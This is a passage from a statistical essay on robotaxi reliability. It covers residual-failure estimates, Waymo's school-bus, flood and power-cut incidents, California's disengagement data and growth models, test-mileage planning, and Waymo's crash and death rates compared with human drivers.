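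Engineers can estimate R(T) without knowing a. The chance that a fault appears exactly once in T miles is rT·e^(−rT), so the expected number of faults that appear exactly once is T·R(T). Dividing the observed number of these faults by the mileage gives the Good–Turing estimate of the residual failure rate. In Koopman's fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise, about 990 kinds would appear exactly once in a billion miles. The estimate would be 0.99 surprises per million miles, indicating that the repairs had achieved almost nothing. The count has to come from driving without repairs, or from records that show when a repaired fault would have occurred again.

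### A worst case for any distribution

Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, give an upper limit on the residual failure rate that holds whatever the distribution of fault rates. A single fault contributes r·e^(−rT) on average. This is small for a common fault, which testing has almost certainly removed, and also for a very rare one, which seldom causes a failure. It is largest when r = 1/T, for a fault that appears about once per test, and its value there is 1/(eT). For N faults,

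R(T) ≤ N / (eT), where e ≈ 2.718.

For Koopman's fleet with 100 kinds of surprise, the bound after a billion miles is one surprise per 27 million miles. That is better than the rate of one per million miles before testing, but far short of the one per 22 billion miles that the fleet achieves on average. For the fleet with 100,000 kinds, the bound is one surprise per 27,000 miles, which is useless because it is worse than the fleet's rate before testing.

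The bound falls tenfold with ten times the testing, while progress in the table is much slower at a = 0.5 or 0.8. These are consistent because, with a power law of that kind, N is so large that the bound lies far above the true rate until the test is long enough to reach the rarest faults. Engineers need to know N to use the bound. They can estimate it for conventional software from the length of the program, but a neural network has no obvious counterpart to lines of code.

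Bishop and Bloomfield think the fault rates of conventional software are closer to a lognormal than to a power law, because a program must pass through a series of branches to reach deeply nested code, and the probabilities of those branches multiply. With the spreads they consider typical of complex software (σ of 2 or 3), the worst-case bound shrinks by a factor of two to three.

Long tests also reduce failures more under a lognormal, because its effective exponent a falls as testing reaches rarer faults. With σ = 3, a drops by about 0.25 each time the faults become ten times rarer. A company whose recent progress matched a = 0.5 would need only about 30 times as much testing for its next tenfold improvement, rather than the 100 times implied by a constant a, and a smaller multiple for the one after. Road situations might behave like this if they are mostly combinations of ordinary conditions,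 such as an icy road, a low sun and a pedestrian. The multiplication argument is weaker for objects and events that are strange in themselves.

### Repairs that fail and repairs that add faults

These calculations assume that every repair works and has no side effects. Failed repairs do little damage if each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of earlier attempts. A fault then survives T miles with probability e^(−qrT), the same as with perfect repairs over qT miles. A team whose repairs work half the time therefore needs twice the mileage, but the exponent doesn't change. Faults that nobody can fix are a bigger problem. If they account for 5% of the initial failure rate, no amount of testing can cut the failure rate more than twentyfold.

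Repairs can also introduce new faults, which Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call fault reinjection in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. This is most damaging when the original faults are rare. In Koopman's fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise, each repair removes a failure that would occur once in 100 billion miles. If one repair in a thousand introduced a fault that occurs once in 100 million miles, the new faults would cancel the entire benefit of the repairs.

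### School buses, a common situation

Waymo ran into this problem with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses. After the change, a car would sometimes stop for a school bus, classify itself as an obstruction to the bus, and drive past it. Waymo linked this behaviour to 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

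Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, before the faulty release, and were adding about two million a week in October, according to NHTSA. At that rate, twelve citations in seven weeks is about one per 1.2 million miles, and the police presumably missed some violations. In Koopman's fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise, one new fault that frequent would cancel the benefit of more than 80,000 repairs.

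Tech Brew, a technology news site, points out that many robotaxi mishaps, including those with school buses, involve situations too common to count as edge cases, the industry's term for rare and unusual ones. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* instead defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represent, however common it is on the road. His definition is useful for predicting where a car will make mistakes, but how long a fault stays hidden depends on how often cars meet the situation. School buses are on the road every school day, and Waymo dates the first known case of the fault to 22 September, within days of the software's wide release.

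Repairing the fault proved harder than finding it. Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars by 17 November 2025 and believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. But Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that the Austin school district had counted five violations since Waymo offered reassurance about its updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of those five might have involved cars still waiting for the correction. However, all affected cars had had it for more than two months by 19 January 2026, when a robotaxi passed a bus while children were waiting to cross, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*.

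In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, noting that a majority of the reported incidents had happened after it. If it was a bare majority, the weekly number of incidents had still fallen substantially. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and nearly a year had passed since, so if the weekly number had stayed the same, roughly four-fifths of the incidents would have come after the repair, even allowing for school holidays. But incidents did continue, which is inconsistent with the model of perfect repair.

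At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove on. Parents and regulators would see the same failure, but correcting the software that caused the autumn incidents could not have prevented this one. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so human drivers may also handle this situation worse than one would hope.

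More training data may not be enough either. Koopman cites a report that a school district tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. He says nobody is sure why this failed, but he suspects end-to-end learning, in which one large network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. It can take a lot of work to find the training examples that will remove an unwanted behavior from such a network. According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, Waymo replied in November 2026 that it had received no school-bus citations since March. Later changes may have worked, but citations don't capture every violation, and schools were closed for part of that time.

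Waymo's recalls over closed freeways raise similar doubts. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis after some had passed ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It issued another recall in November over closed freeway lanes (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). The June repair may have failed, or a different fault may have caused similar behaviour.

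### Floods, and repair by staying away

Flooded roads are closer to Koopman's rare surprises. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross but continued at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026), and nobody was hurt. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and included systems dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been dormant for up to four years.

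Waymo had no software repair ready, so it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Unlike finding and fixing individual faults, this restriction reduces every kind of flood-related failure, including kinds nobody has seen, so its effectiveness doesn't depend on how many faults there are. However, it also reduces service.

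Waymo had turned down a comparable restriction in Austin, where the school district asked it to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off pupils. Koopman asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* how a company should decide whether to keep operating when it knows its software breaks traffic law. Part of the answer depends on how often the fault occurs. A fault that occurs once in 100 billion miles will almost certainly not recur in the eight weeks it takes to repair, while one that occurs once in a million miles will recur about 16 times in that period at Waymo's 2025 mileage. Suspending service is therefore most worthwhile for common faults, especially those with a narrow trigger such as a school run.

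Restrictions depend on good forecasts and a quick response. Waymo tracked the weather and reduced its San Francisco fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still held up traffic on flooded streets and that Waymo paused the service. The measures taken in April concerned faster roads than these city streets.

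### A power cut that affected the whole fleet

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. A Waymo car can normally handle a dead traffic light by treating the junction as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Occasionally, a car at a dark signal sends a request for a human to confirm its decision. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service.

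The backlog is a queueing problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a team can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, waits are short. At 90 a minute, the queue grows by 30 every minute, so after 20 minutes 600 cars are waiting and the newest request will take ten minutes to reach the front. The service could therefore fail even if the cars handled each junction as well as before.

A small test fleet could have driven any number of miles without revealing this weakness, because the failure depends on how many cars need help at the same moment. Waymo says it set up the confirmation procedure early in its deployment and that the procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. A trial of this weakness is a citywide emergency with a full-sized fleet, so 7,000 dark signals on one Saturday are closer to one trial than to 7,000 independent ones.

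Koopman, Kane and Black had warned about such events in 2019. They list clock changes, storms, coordinated cyberattacks, and holidays such as Halloween, when many cars meet people in unfamiliar costumes on the same night. If a previously unknown fault strikes the whole fleet on the same day, engineers have no time to repair it after the first failure, so a company can't argue that a quick repair will limit the harm.

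Stopping is not always safe either. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that a car that stops because it can't handle a situation may block an ambulance or a fire engine. Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests. This should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake could produce a surge of requests for other reasons.

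### Remote help and better generalisation

In his 2026 essay, Koopman argues that the industry has already given up on training cars to handle every rare situation, though it is reluctant to admit this. Remote assistants now deal with many of the cases that the software can't. Koopman regards today's robotaxi as a hybrid of computer and human driver, and he doesn't object to that if companies do it safely. He thinks cars that can manage without remote help are at least a decade away, if they are possible at all.

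Remote help is attractive because an assistant can deal with a situation that nobody has met before. If assistants prevented 90% of the surprises in Koopman's fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise, the distance between surprises would immediately increase tenfold. Without assistants, that improvement would take 230 billion test miles.

But Koopman lists four conditions for remote help to work. The car has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have the time and the controls to resolve it, and make the right decision. If the conditions are independent and equally reliable, preventing 90% of surprises requires each to hold 97.4% of the time, and preventing 99% requires 99.75%. Koopman considers detecting the need for help a huge technical challenge, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not seen. In the Austin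 incident of 12 January, the car stopped and asked for help, but the assistant made the wrong decision. In the San Francisco power cut, assistants couldn't respond in time. Companies also want to employ as few assistants as possible, which leaves less capacity for a surge in requests.

Some developers agree with Koopman about the tail but favor a different remedy. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case does not work because the tail is too long. He argues that cars need to reason about unfamiliar situations, as a newly licensed 16-year-old can. Software built on an understanding of how people behave, he says, would need far less data than the hundreds of millions of miles required for rote learning. Other companies, such as Motional, want to get more from the data they have. Motional's chief executive, Laura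 Major, has said that less than 1% of what its fleet collects is useful, and the company built a system to find that part automatically.

Developers also create rare situations in simulators. If a simulator makes a situation 1,000 times as frequent as it is on the road, engineers can find the associated faults with a thousandth of the mileage, provided the simulation is realistic. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulations test only what somebody has thought of.

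Olson's argument is in effect about how many faults a car has. If the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's example came from only 100 underlying weaknesses, and each repair fixed a whole weakness, that fleet would improve as quickly as the fleet with 100 kinds. A car that learned to recognise deep water, for instance, might handle a burst main as well as a flooded river. The disagreement is therefore about how much a repair helps in situations outside the training data. Waymo's first school-bus correction did not end even the failures with school buses, which is a reason for doubt, although there have been no citations since March, which is more encouraging. Companies could measure the effect directly by leaving whole classes of situation out of training and checking how often the car handles them.

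## California's disengagement reports

Between 2014 and 2026, companies that tested driverless cars in California had to report their disengagements, the occasions when the software stopped driving and a human took over. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, and the companies also reported their mileage, so researchers can calculate the number of disengagements per mile. They can't calculate a rate like this from most records of AI incidents. Several studies have fitted curves to show how the rate changed as testing went on.

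### What counted as a disengagement

The old rule, in the California Code of Regulations under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered disengagements in which the car detected a failure of its own technology or safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For cars without a driver, the second condition was that safety required someone to switch the technology off. Every company with a testing permit had to file an annual report giving the type of road, who or what had initiated each disengagement, a plain-language account of the cause, and each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, note that exact dates are available only from December 2017. Earlier reports gave monthly totals.

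The rule left companies to judge when safe operation "required" a takeover. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later described the rule much more broadly than its text, as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one. A company that read it that broadly would have reported many more disengagements than one that followed the wording closely, even if their cars drove equally well.

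California ended these reports with new regulations on 28 April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV said disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, which the *Order to Adopt* defines as a malfunction that prevents the software from reliably doing its share of the driving. According to the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting began in August 2026 and also covers collisions, hard braking and mileage. Commercial robotaxi services and companies testing without a driver report immobilised vehicles instead of system failures. The new counts leave out precautionary takeovers, so they can't extend the old series.

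### The power-law process and its rivals

The simplest model of a system that improves with use is the power-law process, in which the expected number of events after T miles is

M(T) = K · T^β.

The rate of new events is then K·β·T^(β−1), which is constant if β is 1 and falls as mileage grows if β is below 1. With β = 0.5, quadrupling the total mileage doubles the number of events and halves the current rate. James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed this pattern in the 1960s in records of machines under development, and Larry Crow later turned it into a statistical model. Engineers therefore also call it the Duane or Crow model. It is also called the Weibull process, because the distance to the first event follows a Weibull distribution.

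Estimating β is easy. For n events at mileages t_i in a test that ends at T miles, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

β̂ = n / Σ ln(T / t_i),

with a standard error of about β̂/√n. If β were 0.5, 200 disengagements would determine it to within about 0.035.

The model is connected to the residual failure rate under find-and-fix testing. If engineers perfectly repair each fault the first time it causes a disengagement, and fault rates follow a power law with an exponent a between 0 and 1, then expected disengagements grow as T^a. β then equals a, so a curve drawn from public records would show how many rare faults a car has.

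The studies of California's data also use several rival models, which differ mainly in what they predict for the distant future:

| Model | Expected events by time t | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law process | K · t^β | Events never stop; the rate falls as t^−(1−β) |
| Musa–Okumoto | (1/θ) · ln(1 + θλ₀t) | Events never stop; the rate falls as 1/t |
| Gompertz | A · (c^(d^t) − c) | Events level off at A(1 − c) |
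| Weibull with a ceiling | A · (1 − e^(−k·t^m)) | Events level off at A |
| Spline | A weighted sum of rising curves | No reliable prediction |

In the Musa–Okumoto model, λ₀ is the initial rate and θ controls how quickly it falls. The model corresponds to a fault-rate exponent of a = 0, with the number of very common faults tapering off exponentially. In the Gompertz model, c and d lie between 0 and 1. The Weibull model with a ceiling, which is not the same as the Weibull process, resembles a power law at first and then levels off. The spline can fit data of any shape, so researchers use it to check whether the simpler curves are adequate.

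### Four companies, 2017 to 2019

Hong and colleagues fitted all of these except the power-law process to two years of disengagements at Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. They assume a car's disengagement rate on any day is its mileage that day multiplied by a baseline rate, which changes over time but is the same for all of a company's cars. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed the same records month by month, using a simpler model in which each company's rate per mile changes by a constant percentage every month. The table combines the two studies. The growth coefficient is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate, so a negative number means improvement.

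| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Best simple model | Growth coefficient (standard error) | Overdispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.083 | Gompertz | −0.021 (0.016) | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.120 | Gompertz | −0.072 (0.012) | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | Weibull with a ceiling | −0.146 (0.042) | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | Musa–Okumoto (constant rate) | +0.008 (0.023) | 1.12 |

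The evidence of improvement is strongest for Cruise, whose disengagement rate fell by about 7% a month (95% interval roughly 5% to 9%). Hong and colleagues estimate that it fell by about three-quarters in total, from 0.2 to 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Zoox did not measurably improve, and the Musa–Okumoto curve that best fits its data reduces to a constant rate.

Pony AI's disengagements fell from 10 per 1,000 miles to 0.1, which looks like the most impressive record. But the hundredfold improvement depends on very little early driving, because every disengagement in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about 10 miles a day. Still, Pan and colleagues also find a decline.

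For Waymo, Hong and colleagues report a decline to about 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles, while Pan and colleagues find no clear trend. Pan and colleagues are cautious mainly because of overdispersion, the ratio of the observed variation in monthly counts to the variation a Poisson model predicts. Waymo's ratio is 2.03, so its 224 disengagements provide only about as much information as 110 independent ones. Adjusting for this raises the standard error of Waymo's growth coefficient from 0.011 to 0.016, which is enough to eliminate a weak sign of improvement.

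Disengagements may cluster because a fleet moves to a harder route for a few weeks or receives a bad update. But fitting a trend of the wrong shape also produces overdispersion, which may partly explain Waymo's. According to the parameters Hong and colleagues report, Waymo's fitted rate rises from about 0.08 to 0.09 over the first eight months, then falls to just under 0.06. Neither a constant monthly percentage change nor a power-law process can reproduce a rise followed by a fall.

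These data hardly distinguish between the simple models. Hong and colleagues compare them by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For Waymo, Gompertz beats Musa–Okumoto by 0.08 points, and analysts usually treat a gap of less than 2 as negligible. But taken literally, the Gompertz curve implies that a car driving 1,000 miles a day would disengage about 60 times in the two years and only about 26 more times ever, whereas under Musa–Okumoto disengagements would continue without limit. The spline beats the best simple model by 13 points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI, so the real histories were more irregular than the simple models allow.

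Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars disengaged more often than others in the same fleet after allowing for mileage, and found no sign that they did. Similar software across the fleet would explain this. Every car could still have had the same mixture of common and rare faults, so the result doesn't show that the faults were equally frequent.

### How well the models predict

Zhao and colleagues use their conservative Bayesian method for rare events such as deaths. For disengagements, they tested growth models on a longer Waymo record, with 528 disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, they used the models to predict how far the cars would drive before the next one. They present results for five models, including Musa–Okumoto and the power-law process, which they call Duane.

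Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated, meaning that events it gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then corrected each model using its own past errors, which brought most of them into rough agreement. After the 400th disengagement, the power-law process, Musa–Okumoto and two other models predicted about equally well. They predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If gaps between disengagements are exponentially distributed, that is a rate of about 0.09 per 1,000 miles, close to the rate Hong and colleagues found.

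The fifth model, Goel–Okumoto, remained too optimistic. It assumes a limited number of equally frequent faults, much like Koopman's imaginary fleet with 100 kinds of surprise, so its poor performance is weak evidence that Waymo's faults didn't follow that pattern. But the power-law process and Musa–Okumoto performed equally well, so their predictions don't show whether the exponent a is zero or well above it. A tenfold improvement would take 10 times as much testing if a is zero, and 100 times or more if it is well above zero.

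The test is also less demanding than it looks. Waymo's early reports gave only monthly totals, so Zhao and colleagues placed the disengagements at random points within each month. They repeated this to check that the results were stable, but much of the timing the models had to predict was still artificial. Zhao and colleagues recommend growth models for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe, because if the latest update has made the car worse, a model's estimates won't reflect that until the next failure.

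### From disengagements to test miles

Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, use Waymo's record from 2017 to 2019 to design a pass-or-fail test. A plan specifies how long the cars drive and how many disengagements they may have. In the version with a constant rate, a fleet is unacceptable if it disengages more than once per 13,100 miles and good if it does so less than once per 16,200 miles. At the study's assumed 210 miles a day per car, three of its plans work out as follows:

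| Disengagements allowed | Miles needed | Chance of passing | Chance that a fleet that fails is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144,000 | 64% | 18% |
| 15 | 203,000 | 71% | 14% |
| 21 | 273,000 | 76% | 10% |

Under each plan, a fleet that passes has an 8.6% chance of being unacceptable. That chance is low mainly because Waymo's earlier record already suggested an acceptable rate. A fleet exactly at the unacceptable limit would average 20.8 disengagements in 273,000 miles, so it would pass a test that allows 21 about 57% of the time. Holding that probability to 5% without relying on earlier data, as Kalra and Paddock do for deaths, would take about 397,000 test miles. These plans are therefore unsuitable as they stand for a company without a record like Waymo's.

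The plan's daily mileage also looks high. Waymo's cars averaged less than 60 miles a day in the months they were active, so ten of them would need well over a year to drive 273,000 miles, rather than the 130 days implied by the plan.

In another version, Zheng and colleagues let the rate change during the test, using the Weibull model with a ceiling. Five cars driving 200 miles a day for 157 days, or 157,000 miles, could have up to 11 disengagements and still pass. They would pass about 70% of the time, and a fleet that passed would have a 12.6% chance of being unacceptable. This plan also assumes that past improvement will continue along the fitted curve.

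All these distances are about a thousandth of the 275 million miles needed to test for deaths, because disengagements are thousands of times more common. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the California DMV, describes new rules with a lower minimum. They require 50,000 test miles in each phase for ordinary cars, along with a structured argument that the car is safe. Driving 50,000 miles without any failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that failures happen less than once per 16,700 miles.

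### Why the curve does not reveal the faults

Even if disengagements followed a power law exactly, β would equal the fault-rate exponent only if the cars kept driving in the same conditions, the company kept counting disengagements the same way, and engineers fixed each fault the first time it appeared. None of these assumptions is safe for California's data.

Changing routes can produce a power law even if no faults are repaired. Suppose a fleet disengages once per 1,000 miles in the city and never on motorways, and its software never changes. If the city's share of its driving halves every time its total mileage quadruples, its disengagement rate will follow a power law with β = 0.5. An analyst who mistook this exponent for the fault-rate exponent would conclude that the next tenfold improvement needs 100 times as much testing, even though testing has not improved the software.

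The reported rate could also fall if a company's staff became stricter about which takeovers they counted as required for safety, and the shape of the decline would then depend on their judgement. Zhao and colleagues point out that as the software gets better, test drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, and so fail to take over when they should. They also warn that judging companies by their disengagement rate encourages them to improve the rate instead of safety.

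Software updates can also make a single fault look like a long tail. If a car's only fault is braking too late, and successive updates halve the rate of late braking each time mileage quadruples, the record will again show β = 0.5.

A system can also have a long tail of faults without its disengagements following a power law. If engineers take months to repair a fault, it may cause many disengagements in the meantime, and the total will grow almost in proportion to mileage whatever the distribution of fault rates. Zoox's constant disengagement rate could mean that it had so many rare faults that repairs made no difference, as in Koopman's fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise. It could equally mean that Zoox left a few common faults unrepaired, or moved its cars to harder streets as they improved.

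Hong et al. and Pan et al. also measure trends over calendar time, but how fast a company finds faults depends on how many miles it drives. A company that doubles its fleet should find faults about twice as fast, so the same monthly decline implies different exponents for companies that grow at different speeds.

### Counting causes

To estimate how failure rates are spread across faults, researchers need to know which disengagements had the same cause. The most useful numbers are how many faults appeared exactly once, how many appeared twice, and so on, while the software was unchanged. Suppose that Waymo's software had stayed the same for all 2.71 million miles, and that its 224 disengagements came from 100 faults, 50 of which appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate for unseen faults would then be one disengagement per 54,000 miles, and the share of faults seen once would suggest an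 exponent of about 0.5. If the 224 disengagements had instead come from ten faults, only one of which appeared once, the estimate for unseen faults would be one disengagement per 2.7 million miles. The published analyses of the total rate would give the same results in both cases.

Some studies have used the causes that companies reported. Hong and colleagues cite Lv and colleagues (2018), who examined the reports from 2014 and 2015 and concluded that software issues and limitations were the most common reason for disengaging. Such a category may contain a single fault or thousands. A researcher could try to sort the plain-language descriptions more finely, but similar descriptions may refer to different faults, and the same fault may be described in several ways.

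California's new form gives researchers little help in telling which failures share a fault. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) lists nine cause codes, including software, hardware, weather and construction, but has no field for the software version or the particular fault. It does record the location to four decimal places, or about 11 metres, and repeated failures at the same junction would suggest a common cause. It would be better if companies gave each fault a permanent number and reported that number and the software version with every failure. Researchers could then count the faults seen only once without learning confidential details about them.

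## Robotaxi crashes: how often and how severe

Companies have less control over what counts as a crash than over what counts as a disengagement, so crashes are a better measure of safety. Crashes are also much rarer than disengagements. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate its crash rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is enough mileage to show that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do, but only three of their crashes are known to have caused serious injury or death.

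### Waymo's record

Waymo's safety hub, a regularly updated web page, compares the crash rates of its cars and human drivers on ordinary streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human rates come from police crash records and official mileage, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts any crash in which something touched its car, regardless of fault, and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved.

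Waymo publishes percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which the crash counts can be calculated. For example, a 94.82% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer serious crashes means 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The intervals in the table are calculated by treating crashes as a Poisson count, as Waymo does.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human drivers, per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate |
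|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 1,024 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 | 58 |

A count of three serious crashes is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, a large improvement even at the low end. The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have averaged only about two over the same distance, and would have had none 15% of the time.

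Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes over 170 million miles, 94% over 221 million and 95% over 271 million. All three figures are consistent with the same three crashes, so the apparent improvement may only reflect more driving without another serious crash.

Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police, but it doesn't adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries. Those two comparisons therefore probably understate Waymo's advantage over human drivers.

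### Rarer crashes, and perhaps milder ones

Three of Waymo's 183 injury crashes (1.6%) were serious, compared with 5.7% for human drivers. If Waymo's share had matched the human one, about ten would have been serious, and the chance of three or fewer would be less than 1%. The 95% interval for Waymo's share is 0.3% to 4.7%, which just excludes the human figure.

Two more serious crashes would bring the human figure inside the interval, and the count may be incomplete because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. That crash belongs in the count if the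 police report confirms that the injuries were serious.

Waymo may also record more minor injuries than the 32% correction allows for, which would make its serious share look smaller. Airbag deployments can be used to check this because they don't depend on anyone reporting pain. Waymo had about 4 serious crashes for every 100 in which an airbag went off, compared with 13 for human drivers. These are ratios rather than shares because not every serious crash sets off an airbag. Differences in reporting are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

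The mix of crash types is a more likely explanation. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. The gap was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of the human ones. They also tend to be mild. In *Rise of the machines*, a study of driverless-car crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that 72% of T-bone crashes were or might have been serious enough to report to the police, compared with 20% of front-to-rear crashes.

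A smaller share of serious crashes would fit a lighter severity tail, but one share can't show the tail's shape. As an illustration, if severity follows a power law and a serious crash does at least ten times as much harm as the mildest injury crash, the severity exponent s would be about 1.25 for human drivers and 1.8 for Waymo (95% interval 1.3 to 2.5). Waymo's interval includes values above and below 2, so even under these assumptions the data don't settle whether the variance of the harm is finite. A lognormal distribution could produce the same shares.

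Measuring the harm in each of the three serious crashes would not help much, because an exponent estimated from three values has a standard error of 58%. Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 values above the cutoff in their hard test. At its present rate of serious crashes, Waymo would have to drive 90 billion miles to collect that many, which would take more than 400 years at its spring 2026 mileage.

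A continuous measure of severity would make use of the milder crashes too. Waymo already estimates how much each collision changed a vehicle's velocity, which is a good predictor of injury. But its hub gives only the share of crashes in which the change was below 1 mph (41%). The full distribution would show much more about the tail. The distribution couldn't follow a power law indefinitely, because the speed of city traffic limits how large the change in velocity can be.

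### Deaths and the RAND test

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. Its count of serious crashes covers deaths, so that count includes at most three fatal crashes through June 2026.

At least two fatal crashes involved its driverless cars in that period. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, then was hit by another car and died. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Dallas crash happened outside the hub's five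 cities and after its cutoff.

Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, but with two deaths, which raises the requirement to 578 million. Their record shows, with the same confidence, only that their death rate is below 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate that RAND used. The calculation counts all deaths, regardless of who was at fault.

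However, the RAND benchmark is too strict for this purpose. RAND's human rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, while counting every death in a crash with a Waymo divides them by Waymo's miles alone. Suppose that two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person. The first method gives one death per 200 miles, but the second gives one per 100 miles for each car. Waymo makes the same point about crash rates in general.

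The human data in Teoh and colleagues' study allow a fairer comparison. They include 4,895 driver involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on urban roads other than motorways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A test against that rate would need 136 million miles if there were no fatal crashes and about 285 million if there were two. Waymo's record falls slightly short of 285 million miles. Even if it were long enough, it would be weaker evidence than a planned test because nobody fixed its length in advance.

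No single version of Waymo's software has passed the RAND test. Waymo's entire record is shorter than 275 million miles, and it combines every version the company has used. Waymo says that splitting the miles into smaller portions would reduce the comparison's statistical power. Its cars drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, a version would have to stay unchanged for 16 months to complete 275 million miles, or eight months to complete 136 million.

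### Fault and empty cars

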